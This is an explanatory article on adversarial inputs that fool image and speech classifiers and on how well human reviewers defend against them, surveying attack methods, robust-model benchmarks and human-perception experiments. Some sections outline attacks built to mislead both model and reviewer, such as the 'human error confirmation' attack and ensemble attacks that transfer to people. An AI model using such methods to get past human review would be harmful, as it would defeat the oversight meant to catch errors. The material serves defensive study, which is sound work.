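# Human perception and expert review as a defence against inputs that fool machine-learning models

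## Adversarial inputs and the roles a person can play

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-known ones are photographs altered so slightly that a person still names the object correctly while an image-recognition model names something else. Since people often still get the right answer, one obvious defence is to have a qualified reviewer check, decide or correct some of the model's cases, an arrangement called expert in the loop. How much protection this gives depends on how the attack works and on what the reviewer can see and do.

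### How a classifier works and how an attacker fools it

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories. It receives an image as a list of numbers giving the brightness of every pixel in red, green and blue. Most modern image classifiers are deep neural networks, which Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, describe as very large collections of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, the weights. The network takes in tens of thousands of pixels and computes a score for each category (1,000 categories for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs), and the category with the highest score is the answer. Training adjusts the weights on labelled examples until the errors fall, so nobody writes the rules for telling a cat from a car.

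This works very well on ordinary photographs. In 2012 a network called AlexNet learned from 1.2 million pictures and then classified 50,000 new ones. Its five best guesses missed the right category 16.4% of the time, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's competition winner. By 2023 the best networks had reduced that error to below 1%.

To train a network, a computer calculates how to change each weight slightly to lower the error. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and use nearly the same calculation to find how to change each pixel to raise the error. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a toy network that computes a logical AND of two inputs. The slope of the output with respect to each input shows where the answer switches from 0 to 1, and an input just short of that boundary needs only a small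 change to cross it. On a network that reads handwritten digits, the method made the network misread a digit as any other digit the attacker chose in 97.10% of attempts. It altered 4.02% of the input values on average and took less than a second per image. The method requires the network's weights. An attacker without them can still submit inputs, observe the answers and adapt, but this is harder.

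In symbols, the attacker starts from an ordinary input x and adds a perturbation d:

$$x' = x + d, \qquad |d_i| \le e \ \text{ for every pixel value } i$$

The number e is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to any one value. Computers usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale this to run from 0 to 1. A budget of e = 8/255 therefore means eight steps up or down, so a pixel value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. This is only about 3% of the full range in either direction, but the attacker may change every value at once, each in the direction that does the most damage. An image in CIFAR-10, a widely used dataset with ten categories, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total.

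Other budgets measure size differently, as in the digit experiment, which counted the number of changed values. A third kind limits the overall length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. A common limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Changing all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 gives a length of about 1.74, so the two limits allow attacks of quite different strength, and a claim that a model "resists attack" means little unless the reader knows the budget.

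### Kinds of adversarial input

Small perturbations are the most studied kind of adversarial input. Papernot and colleagues recount an early example in which a change that people could not notice made a network classify a vehicle as an ostrich.

With a visible patch, by contrast, the attacker leaves most of the image alone and changes one region by any amount. For example, someone might stick a garish printed square on a stop sign so that a car's camera system reads it as a speed limit sign. Any passer-by can see the square and still recognise the stop sign.

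Fooling images are patterns made without an original image, in which a person sees no object but a model confidently identifies one. Papernot and colleagues also recount an example in which a network classified a noise-filled picture as a television. A person would correctly say that the picture shows no object, an answer unavailable to a classifier that must always choose a label from its list.

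Natural adversarial images are unaltered photographs that a model misclassifies. For example, a model might label a photograph of a squirrel on a wet grey rock, with high confidence, as a sea lion. Nobody designed that input to fool the model, so it falls outside the strict definition of an adversarial example, but an attacker could collect such photographs and use them.

Unrestricted changes are not limited by a pixel budget. An attacker might tilt a photograph of a bus by a few degrees, darken it, or generate a new picture of a bus, and keep whichever version the model gets wrong. A slight tilt can change many pixel values by far more than a budget of eight steps would allow, yet a viewer would hardly care. The pixel budget is convenient for calculation but only roughly approximates what people notice.

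For the same reason, the definition of an adversarial input should not include "imperceptible". *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) sets out the usual textbook account, in which the perturbation is not noticeable to humans "and, therefore", the true class stays the same while the model's answer changes. A change that nobody can see does leave the true class alone, but so do many visible changes, like the square on the stop sign or a scatter of specks over a handwritten 3. An input is adversarial because it is intended to cause a wrong answer. Stealth is an extra condition that matters only when somebody is watching. It is also a poor basis for a definition because it varies with the viewer, the screen and the time available.

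For everyday images, the right answer is usually the label that people give, because the categories are human ones. No instrument can determine whether a photograph shows a cat, and the people who use the system want it to agree with them. Researchers then assume that an altered image keeps its original label, which is reasonable when the allowed change is small. If the allowed change is large enough, an attacker could redraw a 3 as an 8, and a model that answered "8" would be correct. In other fields, the truth has a separate source. A biopsy can show that a radiologist misread a scan, so the notation must distinguish the expert's label from the truth.

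### How far automatic defences get

Human reviewers are useful because models cannot yet reliably resist such inputs on their own. The leading automatic defence is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on perturbed inputs so that it learns to resist them. The result is called a robust model. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, reports each model's accuracy on untouched test images and its robust accuracy, the share of images it still classifies correctly under a standard set of attacks. In the CIFAR-10 table of April 2026, where attacks may change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range, an undefended network scores 94.78% on untouched images and 0.0% under attack. The best robust model scores 93.68% and 73.71%. An attacker can therefore make that model misclassify about 26 images in 100, including about six that it would misclassify without an attack.

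Harder tasks widen the gap. With 100 categories instead of ten, the best entry on RobustBench scores 75.22% on untouched images and 42.66% under attack. For ImageNet, at half the budget (4/255), *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 78.80% without attack and 62.12% under attack for the top model. The latter figure may slightly overstate the state of the art, because *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) re-tested two strong ImageNet models on a sample of 5,000 images and measured about 58% under attack for each. Measured robust accuracy also depends on the strength of the attacks used. For example, a stronger attack cut the second-placed CIFAR-10 model's score from 75.28% to 73.10%.

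Accuracy under attack has risen from 44.04% for a well-known 2018 defence to 73.71% now. But Bunzel found that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, perhaps because the method has reached its limit or because fewer people submit entries. Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered photographs, by an average of 8.5 points on ImageNet compared with ordinary models of the same architecture. All these figures concern small perturbations within a fixed budget, so they don't show how well the models resist patches, fooling images or unrestricted changes.

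### When a second opinion can help

For an input x, f(x) is the model's answer, h(x) is the person's answer and y is the true answer. Vadillo and colleagues distinguish four cases, each with a different consequence for a system with a human reviewer.

| Case | Who is right | What review can do |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) = h(x) = y | Both | Nothing to correct; the review only takes time |
| f(x) ≠ y, h(x) = y | The person only | The person can correct the model |
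| f(x) = y, h(x) ≠ y | The model only | The person may overturn a correct answer |
| f(x) ≠ y, h(x) ≠ y | Neither | The person cannot supply the right answer |

A typical attack takes an input that a person and a model would both get right and alters it so that only the person gets it right. Human review can correct only this kind of error. If the person and the model are both wrong, they may give the same wrong answer, and their agreement then looks like confirmation.

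How much a reviewer can improve a system depends on whether they are right where the model is wrong, as well as on their overall accuracy. If the person always has the last word, the system's accuracy changes by the share of inputs on which only the person is right, minus the share on which only the model is right. If the person and the model each get 900 of 1,000 images right and fail on the same 100, the reviewer corrects nothing. If their errors are unrelated, the person is right on 90 of the model's 100 failures but wrong on 90 images that the model had right, so letting the person make every decision again gains nothing. Handing over only the model's 100 failures would raise the total to 990. Vision scientists measure this overlap with error consistency, which Wichmann and Geirhos explain as the degree to which people and machines err on the same individual images. An attack adds model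 errors, which shifts the balance towards the person, provided that the altered images do not mislead the person too.

An attacker who knows that a person reviews the model's output can target the two together. Vadillo and colleagues describe a "human error confirmation" attack, in which a doctor misreads a difficult scan that the model would have classified correctly. The attacker alters the scan so that the model repeats the doctor's mistake. The diagnosis is no worse than it would have been without a model, but the doctor no longer sees a conflicting result that might have prompted a second look.

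A reviewer who knows the right answer must also be able to act on it. Vadillo and colleagues argue that when the user can see the model's output, an attack's success depends on whether the user can correct the error or control its consequences. They give the example of a doctored traffic sign, which does serious harm only if the driver fails to take over promptly. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres every second, so the driver has little time to react, whereas a moderator who reviews a suspicious picture before it goes online can take ten minutes. The same human judgement may therefore help a great deal in moderation but hardly at all in a moving car.

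Reviewers also vary in competence. Many people can recognise an animal as a reptile but can't name the species, so h(x) has to stand for a particular reviewer's answer on a particular task. How easily people name a cat is weak evidence of how well a pathologist will read an altered slide.

### Two senses of "human intuition", and four jobs

Writers sometimes claim that human intuition is a guide to adversarial inputs, which can refer to two abilities. The first is labelling an altered input correctly. For example, a person still calls an altered vehicle a "vehicle", so h(x') = y. The second is guessing the model's wrong label. For example, an experimenter shows someone a patch of noise, explains that a machine has named it, and asks which name the machine gave. If the machine's label was "television" and the person picks it, they have predicted f(x') without believing that the noise shows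 a television.

Only the first ability provides a correct answer to replace the model's. The second may help a developer anticipate mistakes, or suggest that people and networks respond to some of the same features, but a reviewer could be excellent at it without correcting any of the model's errors. Experiments on human labelling therefore depend heavily on the exact question participants are asked.

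A person can help defend a model against adversarial inputs in four ways. The easiest, in principle, is to notice tampering. A reviewer who spots an odd texture or a stray sticker can stop the case without knowing the right label, although a perturbation kept small enough may leave nothing to spot.

The reviewer can also decide cases that the model refers to them, which is called deferral. The rule or model that chooses these cases is the router. The router matters at least as much as the reviewer, because an attacked image that the model gets wrong with high confidence may never reach the reviewer.

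A third role is to judge explanations, which are shown with a model's answer to indicate why the model gave it. The most common kind for images is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the input that most affected the answer. If a model reports a tumour but the map highlights a corner of the image, a radiologist has reason to doubt the answer, unless the attacker has altered the explanation too. Explanations can also worsen automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when one's own judgement or the evidence contradicts it.

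Finally, the reviewer can correct the model itself by supplying labels or marking misleading features for developers to use in further training. Both the benefit and any mistakes then carry over to later cases. For example, if an altered image fools the reviewer, the next version of the model will be trained on the wrong label.

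## What people see in inputs that fool a model

Most people still see the right answer when the perturbation is small, although few experiments have measured this. Many more experiments have asked people to guess the model's wrong answer.

### Whether people keep the right label

Papernot and colleagues, whose attack made a network misread handwritten digits, also showed altered digits to people. They recruited 349 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks, and asked whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. Participants named 95.3% of the unaltered digits correctly. They still named about 90% correctly when the attack had changed up to 14.29% of the pixels (112 of the image's 784), but only 71% when it had changed more. The attack nearly always fooled the network, and its successful attempts changed only 32 pixels on average, which is within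 the range that lowered people's accuracy by about five percentage points.

Papernot and colleagues concluded that people could not perceive the perturbation, but the researchers had only asked them which digit they saw. The attack set each chosen pixel to full intensity, and a person can easily see specks scattered over a 4 and still read it as a 4.

Photographs are harder to test because they often contain several things. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) describes an attack that cut a network's accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 77.31% to 7.96%. Online workers then reviewed the network's answers on the altered photographs, and an answer counted as acceptable if at least four in five workers agreed with it. They found 22.01% of the answers acceptable, nearly three times the share that matched the official labels. Often the object the network named was in the photograph but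 was not the official label. If an attack changes the answer from "desk" to "monitor" on a photograph of an office, the benchmark counts an error, but a reviewer who sees the monitor may well approve the answer. The workers only judged the network's answers and did not name the objects themselves, so the experiment did not measure human accuracy.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated human accuracy under attack at about 90%, compared with 74% for their best robust model. They used small CIFAR-10 photographs and a budget of 8/255, and based the human estimate on altered images that had fooled the model. The estimate is rough because only members of the research group viewed the images, and on a small scale.

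Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the remaining 10% to images that no longer fit their original label, such as a horse that viewers no longer call a horse. This matters for any system that relies on reviewers, because no reviewer can recover the original label by looking at such an image. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) also reports that perturbations made people less accurate when they had little time to look.

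On the other 90%, people still classify the 32-by-32-pixel photographs more accurately than the best robust models do. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many robust models of different sizes on different amounts of data and extrapolated the trend. They estimated that matching human accuracy through scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. Better training methods could reduce the computation needed.

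### Guessing the model's answer

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) tested whether people could predict a fooled model's output. The experimenters told participants that a machine had looked at some pictures and sometimes gave surprising answers, and asked them to guess those answers. They ran eight experiments, seven with 200 online participants each and one with 400, and excluded people who quit early or clicked through too fast.

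The first experiment used 48 images that an evolutionary algorithm had produced to fool AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. AlexNet labelled one of them, a round golden blob, as a bagel. For each image, participants chose between AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from the other images. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. For 45 of the 48 images, participants as a group preferred AlexNet's label to the random one.

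A random alternative is often easy to dismiss. For example, a golden blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel just because of its colour. So the second experiment offered AlexNet's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel" for the golden blob. Participants still favoured the first choice more often than chance on 71% of the images. The 71% is a share of images, not of participants' answers.

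In the next two experiments, participants saw all 48 labels at once. One group guessed the machine's label. The other was asked "What is this?", with no mention of guessing a machine's answer, and chose from the same list. In both groups, about nine in ten participants matched AlexNet more often than chance. In the guessing group, AlexNet's label was among the five most frequently chosen for 63% of the images.

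Another experiment used eight fooling images that look like coloured television static. Participants read a label, such as "robin", looked at five photographs of robins and picked the static image that matched best. Of the participants, 81% did better than chance. They also improved over the eight trials, which suggests that practice might help, although eight trials are very few.

The remaining three experiments used pictures of real things:

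- For 100 of Papernot and colleagues' altered digits, participants guessed which digit the network had read, and could not answer with the original digit. 89% of them beat chance.
- For 22 photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, they chose between the network's label and a random one. One of these photographs showed a subway train that the network had labelled as a milk can. 87% beat chance.
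- For 106 computer renderings of everyday objects with a misleading surface texture, such as an orange that the network labelled as a power drill, they made the same kind of choice. 83% beat chance.

Participants could guess these labels without being fooled themselves. Zhou and Firestone compare this to seeing a cloud that looks like a dog without thinking it is one.

A reviewer who notices odd marks on a speed limit sign and suspects an attack might work out which speed the attacker wanted the car to read, because there are only a few possibilities. Zhou and Firestone doubted that this would work for perturbations spread thinly over a whole photograph. In a well-known example, a network labels a panda as a gibbon, and they did not expect anyone to see the gibbon. Some such perturbations are too small to alter any pixel on a monitor.

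### How strong the agreement was

Most of the figures in these experiments count the participants who beat chance, and with many answer options it takes very little to do so. A participant who guesses blindly among 48 labels for 48 images should match the network about once, so two matches are enough to count as agreement. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, worked out how blindfolded participants would have scored. The probability of exactly k matches is

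$$P(k) = \binom{48}{k}\left(\frac{1}{48}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{47}{48}\right)^{48-k}$$

This gives 37.2% for exactly one match and about 26.4% for two or more. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches, and half of those with exactly one, as agreeing with AlexNet. By that count, about 45% of participants would have agreed with it if they had guessed at random. The observed figures of 88% and 90% are well above that, so there is some agreement, but they are a poor measure of how much.

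Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed the original data to calculate the share of images on which an average participant gave the network's answer. The table lists their figures beside Zhou and Firestone's.

| What participants did | Participants who beat chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling image: network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling image: network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
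| Fooling image: guess the network's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling image: "What is this?", from 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static: match a label to one of eight images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digit: guess the network's misreading | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photograph with a noise patch: network's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Textured object: network's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

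When shown altered digits, the case closest to a real attack, participants chose the network's answer about one time in six, compared with one in nine for blind guessing. When choosing from 48 labels, they disagreed with AlexNet on about 43 of 48 images. None of the 335 participants in these two experiments agreed with the network on as many as half of the images.

A few images also accounted for much of the agreement. One "fooling image" that AlexNet labelled as a chain-link fence does look like one. Agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 images. Many of the others had a colour or curve that fitted several labels, so participants could rule out most of the list and guess among the rest.

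Dujmović and colleagues tested that explanation by changing the answer options for ten of the fooling images, with four labels offered for each. One image contains a fluorescent orange curve, which the network labelled as a volcano with over 99% confidence. For that image, one group of 100 people chose between "volcano" and three competing labels, "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which could also involve a glowing curve. A second group chose between the network's label and three random ones. Across the ten images, participants agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the other labels were random and 28.5% of the time when they were competing. Guessing would give 25%.

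The choice of image mattered just as much. The algorithm had produced five fooling images for each category, and the network was equally confident about all of them. Participants agreed with the network well above chance when they saw the image that other people had rated most like the category, but below chance when they saw the one rated least like it. If people and the network recognised a penguin by the same features, participants should have agreed with the network about any of the five penguin images.

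The team also easily found images on which people agreed with the networks no more often than chance. This was true of images that look like static and fool a digit-reading network. It was also true of new static-like images that the team made to fool two ImageNet networks, and agreement was not significantly above chance for any single one of them. The last experiment used 20 images that fooled at least nine out of ten networks. Two networks picked at random agreed on these images more than 90% of the time. When the options included competing labels, people chose the networks' label less often than they would have by guessing.

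Even if the experimenters deliberately made the task hard by picking the competing labels by eye, a person who used the same features as AlexNet should have found the choice easy. AlexNet had all of those labels among its 1,000 and was still almost certain of its answer. The participants also agreed with one another more than with the networks, so they weren't answering at random.

Reviewers have a modest ability to identify the wrong answer an attacker was aiming for, and it depends heavily on the options they are considering. They can sometimes pick out the attacker's target if they already have a short list of likely wrong answers, but will usually guess wrong without one.

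### Tests that do not ask for a name

An experiment can also make the opposite error and miss knowledge that people have. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, point out that anyone can inspect a model's answer, whereas people often know things they cannot put into words. For example, people who wrongly predict where a ball will fly when it leaves a swinging pendulum can still place a cup in the right spot to catch it. An experimenter who only asks people to name what they perceive may therefore exaggerate the difference between people and machines. The remedy is a more sensitive test, such as a choice between two options or a task that people can do only if they have understood something.

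Researchers built voice commands that a speech-recognition program understood but that sounded like noise to people. They started with an ordinary synthetic voice and removed the parts of the sound the program did not use. No listener could transcribe the result, and the researchers concluded that none had understood it.

Lepori and Firestone made new clips by the same method and ran five experiments, recruiting 100 people for each. In the first, participants heard 54 clips both forwards and backwards and said which version contained English. Later experiments asked them to supply the last word of a familiar phrase ("It is no use crying over spilled ...") or to solve a simple sum spoken in the distorted voice. Participants succeeded in all five, even though they could not easily write down what they heard.

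The backwards clips make this result more convincing than most of the guessing experiments with images. A clip has the same length, loudness and pitches in either direction, so participants could not succeed by noticing a superficial difference between the versions. Dujmović and colleagues used competing labels for much the same reason. However, the participants who heard the clips knew that some contained English, and the experimenters chose phrases that most people know. Someone whose phone suddenly plays a burst of noise gets no such warning. The attacked program was also an older one without a neural network, so the speech in newer attacks may be harder to make out.

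Partial understanding can be enough for a defender. A phone owner who catches only "9-1-1", or just realises that the noise is speech, can stop the phone before it acts. A reviewer who must supply the right answer needs to understand more.

People may also be able to recognise objects in the perturbations added to photographs. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), participants saw perturbations without the original photographs and picked a label for each. In one setting they chose the correct object 80.7% of the time, where guessing would give 5%. Twelve people judged each of four sets of perturbations, and the researchers dropped the best and worst scores in each set. Participants recognised the true object rather than the model's wrong answer, which suggests that these perturbations worked partly by masking the object's features. A reviewer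 could not easily use this method, however, because they would need the original photograph to isolate the perturbation.

### Images that split robust models

The networks in most of these experiments had no protection against attack. Robust models might classify images more as people do, and there is some evidence for this, because images that researchers design to change a robust model's answer tend to affect people too. If robust models used the same category boundaries as people, a human reviewer would add little.

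Ordinary photographs cannot show whether a model classifies images the way people do. People and good models give the same label to most of them, so two models with very different decision boundaries can both appear to match human judgement. A stricter test uses controversial stimuli, which are images designed to make two models disagree. If one model labels an image "lion" and the other labels it "race car", a person's answer can match only one of them.

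Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, built 1,008 such images from four robust ImageNet models. Earlier researchers had searched pixel by pixel, and when they set one robust model against another, the result often looked like nothing at all. Reznik and colleagues instead used an image generator, a network that turns a set of numbers into something like a photograph. They searched for numbers u whose image x(u) made this total as small as possible:

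$$L(u) = -\log f_A(\text{lion} \mid x(u)) - \log f_B(\text{race car} \mid x(u))$$

Here f_A(lion | x) is the probability that model A gives to "lion", and f_B(race car | x) is the probability that model B gives to "race car". The total approaches zero only if both models are nearly certain of their conflicting answers. An evolutionary algorithm tried 22 sets of numbers at a time, used the best to choose the next 22, and repeated this for up to 500 rounds. The team ran this search for all six pairs of models and every ordered pair drawn from eight categories, and kept the three most divisive images for each combination.

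Sixty online participants then judged the images, with ten people judging each one. They chose between the two labels and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. They had no time limit.

People mostly agreed with one another. The majority answer of the other nine viewers predicted a participant's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, while the four robust models predicted it 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The models did no better on images where all ten people agreed. When participants said they were certain, the models matched them 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, and the majority of the other viewers matched them about 93% of the time.

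The design forces the four scores to average about 50%, because the two models behind each image always give opposite answers and every human choice matches exactly one of them. The informative result is that no model stood out. A model with human-like boundaries would have matched people's choices on almost all of its images and pushed the other models' scores well below 50%. To check this, Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose choices followed one of the models. That model scored 85.5% to 87.9%, so a high score was possible. A second measure, which also accounted for people's and models' confidence, found a weak match for two of the four models.

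The test is also somewhat unfairly hard on the models, because the researchers searched for each model's weak points but nobody can show one person thousands of trial images to find theirs. The models agreed with participants more often, 64.6% to 72.0% of the time, on images built to make other models disagree.

The fairest comparison uses 17 other robust models that played no part in making the images. On average, these models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, and the best of them reached 73.2%. Participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust models in this group did not agree noticeably more with people, so a developer cannot assume that a model higher on the leaderboard will judge images more like a reviewer.

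This does not contradict the models' scores under attack. Adversarial training teaches a model to keep its answer only within a small distance of each training photograph, and these images are further away. An attacker who isn't limited to small pixel changes could use such images. The 17 models also agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so a second robust model would be a poor substitute for a human reviewer on these images. But the participants had only two labels to choose from, so the experiment does not show how well they would have named the images unaided.

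### Where models now equal or beat people

People are no longer generally much better than models at recognising damaged or distorted pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six distortions that were unlikely to appear even in the huge collections of web images used to train some models. The team tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who made 11,400 judgements in total in a darkened laboratory. Each person saw a picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose one of 16 categories, such as "dog" or "chair". The team compared the best person with the best model at five strengths of each distortion.

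| Distortion | Best person against best model |
|---|---|
| Small stickers of other images cover parts of the picture | Model far ahead |
| Overlapping circles, squares and stars cover the object | Model far ahead |
| A checkerboard makes neighbouring areas much lighter or darker | Model far ahead |
| Many small pictures of similar colour replace the original's tiles | About equal |
| Digital glitches shift strips of the image and its colours | About equal |
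| Bent vertical lines replace the picture | About equal; person ahead at the greatest strength |

People may not keep their lead over models on vertical lines. Training one large model on distorted pictures raised its average accuracy on vertical lines from 51.2% to 93.6%. The participants had no comparable training and only a few seconds per picture. A reviewer with more time might do better.

Li and colleagues applied the same six distortions to every picture and did not search for the version that would do most harm to a particular model, so the distortions are not attacks. A model that copes well with random stickers may still fail on one that an attacker has designed for it. The experiment does show that a picture's strange appearance is not, by itself, a good reason to trust a person over a model.

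A reviewer can still be useful when the model is more accurate. Li and colleagues measured error consistency, which is 1 when two observers fail on exactly the same images and 0 when their failures overlap no more than chance. It ranged from 0 to 0.4 between people and models. If a model is right on 90 images in 100, a person is right on 80, and their errors are unrelated, the person would be right on about eight of the model's ten failures. The person would also be wrong on about 18 of the images that the model got right, so the system gains only if it can tell which cases to hand over.

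An attacker can also widen the gap in the model's favour. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, turned the usual attack around. Instead of making a small change that alters the model's answer, he made a large change that leaves the answer alone:

$$\|x' - x\| \ge e \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') = y$$

The number e is now the minimum size of the perturbation, measured as its overall length. On CIFAR-10, where attackers usually have to stay below a length of 0.5, Borji used lengths up to 16. The photographs became coloured noise, but the model still gave the original label with almost complete confidence.

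Five people then tried to name the objects. They were right on 85% of the untouched pictures, 63% when the change had a length of 5, 37% at 8 and 8% at 16. At the largest change they chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time. The model named every picture correctly, because the attack was designed to keep it right. There were only 12 judgements at the largest change, so the exact human figures could easily be far off, but the fall itself is hard to doubt. An adversarially trained model kept 45% accuracy under ordinary attacks but was just as easy to hold to its original answer.

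The model counts as right and the person as wrong only because the noise started out as, say, a picture of a dog. A second network of a different design, which the attack had not targeted, recognised fewer than half of the same images at the largest change. The surviving signal was largely specific to the first model, and nobody who looked at the picture could confirm that model's answer. "Cannot tell" is the most useful answer a reviewer can give for such an image, provided that the system offers that option and does not count it as a mistake.

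## Altered images that mislead people as well

Borji's noisy images left people unable to name the object while the model stayed right. But an attacker who has to get past a reviewer needs an altered image that the person and the model both get wrong, preferably in the same way. Several teams have made images that push people towards a model's wrong answer. The effect ranges from barely measurable to very strong, depending mostly on which model the researchers attacked and how much they allowed the image to change.

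### From a model to a person

An attacker who has a network's weights can calculate how each pixel affects its answer, but cannot do this for a person. However, attacks often transfer, so an image made to fool one network also fools another with a different design or different training photographs. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues treated the human viewer as one more unknown network. They built on an earlier finding that an image that fools five networks at once is more likely to fool a sixth.

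They attacked ten networks together. In outline, to push a photograph x of a cat towards "dog", the attacker looks for an altered image x' that makes this total as small as possible:

$$L(x') = -\sum_{k=1}^{10} \log P_k(\text{dog} \mid x'), \qquad |x'_i - x_i| \le e$$

Here P_k(dog | x') is the probability that network k gives to "dog". The computer calculates how the total changes with each pixel value, moves every value a small step in the direction that lowers the total, cuts back any change beyond the budget e, and repeats. A change that exploits a quirk of one network has little effect on the other nine, so the search favours patterns that all ten respond to, and people may respond to some of those patterns too.

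Elsayed and colleagues also put a retina-like layer in front of the networks that blurs the image more towards its edges. The eye sees fine detail only near the centre of gaze, so without the blur the attack might have relied on detail that no viewer could see.

Another method is to attack a single robust model. Such a model resists very small changes, so an attack has to alter the image more substantially, and viewers often find that the result looks a little like the target.

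Whichever method they use, experimenters must show that people respond to the specific pattern added to the image. Any added noise makes an image harder to read, so a drop in accuracy is weak evidence without a comparison to images with other noise.

### Images seen for a fifteenth of a second

Elsayed and colleagues tested 38 people in a dimly lit room. Each image appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns in quick succession to limit further processing. Participants then pressed one of two buttons to choose between two categories. Each session used one pair: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 32 brightness steps out of 255, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, and people could see the change on the screen.

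For comparison, the team turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. This kept the amount of speckle the same, but the speckle no longer lined up with the object. The upside-down perturbations changed the answers of two further test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, whereas the original attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time.

People made modestly more errors with the upright version. If each participant counts once for every pair of categories they worked on, 61 of 91 did worse with the upright version than with the upside-down one. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, for an experiment with the same design and number of people. Their team included all seven of the earlier researchers.

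In another part of the experiment, neither option was correct. Participants might see an aeroplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog", with only "cat" and "dog" as options. The attack's budget was 40 steps. For all three pairs, participants chose the attacker's option more often than chance. Poor image quality cannot explain this, because speckle alone does not favour dogs over cats. The bias was clear in quick answers but not significant in the slowest third.

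Elsayed and colleagues state that their images generally did not fool people who could look for as long as they liked. Their direct evidence was limited to the pictures, which readers could inspect, and a follow-up email survey that 13 participants answered. Veerabadran and colleagues later gave 50 people the cat-and-dog task without a time limit. The error rate was 13.5% for the attacked images and 8.9% for the comparison images. A small effect therefore remained, but the team concedes that the perturbation may simply have covered parts of the animal that people needed to see.

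### A preference that persists without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues also tried much smaller changes, with limits ranging from 2 to 16 brightness steps, and let people look for as long as they wanted. To detect such a weak influence, they had to change the task. Participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph and picked the one that looked more like a given object. For example, they might choose which of two copies of an omelette photograph looked more like a cat, when one had been pushed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Google DeepMind (2024), where many of the researchers worked, compares the effect to seeing a vase of flowers and sensing a hint of cat about it.

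The team ran three versions of the experiment with just under 400 people each. Across all sizes of change, participants chose the copy the attack favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected from guessing. In the version with two competing targets, they chose it on 52% of trials when the change was limited to 2 steps. A network the attack had not targeted chose it on 85.3%.

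A simple calculation gives a feel for these numbers. Suppose that the perturbation decides the choice on a share s of trials and that the viewer guesses on the rest:

$$\text{agreement} = s + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

An agreement of 52% then means that the perturbation decided 4% of the choices. For the network, the share is about 71%.

The human effect is tiny but hard to dismiss. Participants who saw the omelettes gave systematically different answers when the experimenters asked which copy was more truck-like instead of more cat-like, so they were not just picking the cleaner copy. Nobody, however, mistook the omelette for a cat. If r(x, c) stands for how strongly an image x reminds a viewer of category c, the task asked only whether

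$$r(x_1, \text{cat}) > r(x_2, \text{cat})$$

A real misidentification requires

$$r(x_1, \text{cat}) > r(x_1, \text{omelette})$$

An altered image can influence people's judgements without making them misidentify it. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people single altered images and asked what they were, people made relatively few errors, even when pixel values had been changed by up to 16 steps on the 0–255 scale.

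A bias of this size would hardly affect a reviewer who has to say what a photograph shows. It could matter more for judgements without a firm right answer, if an attacker can reach a great many people. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that someone might alter a politician's photograph to make the face seem more trustworthy, but they did not test this.

### Attacks computed on robust models

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found far stronger effects by attacking robust models. They recruited 119 people online and showed them each image for 200 milliseconds, with no masking pattern after it. Participants then chose, in their own time, one of nine animal labels, including dog, frog, bird and crab.

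The budget limited the overall length of the perturbation, to at most 30 in the main results. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If every value changes by the same amount c, on a scale from 0 to 1, the length is

$$\|d\| = c\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388\,c$$

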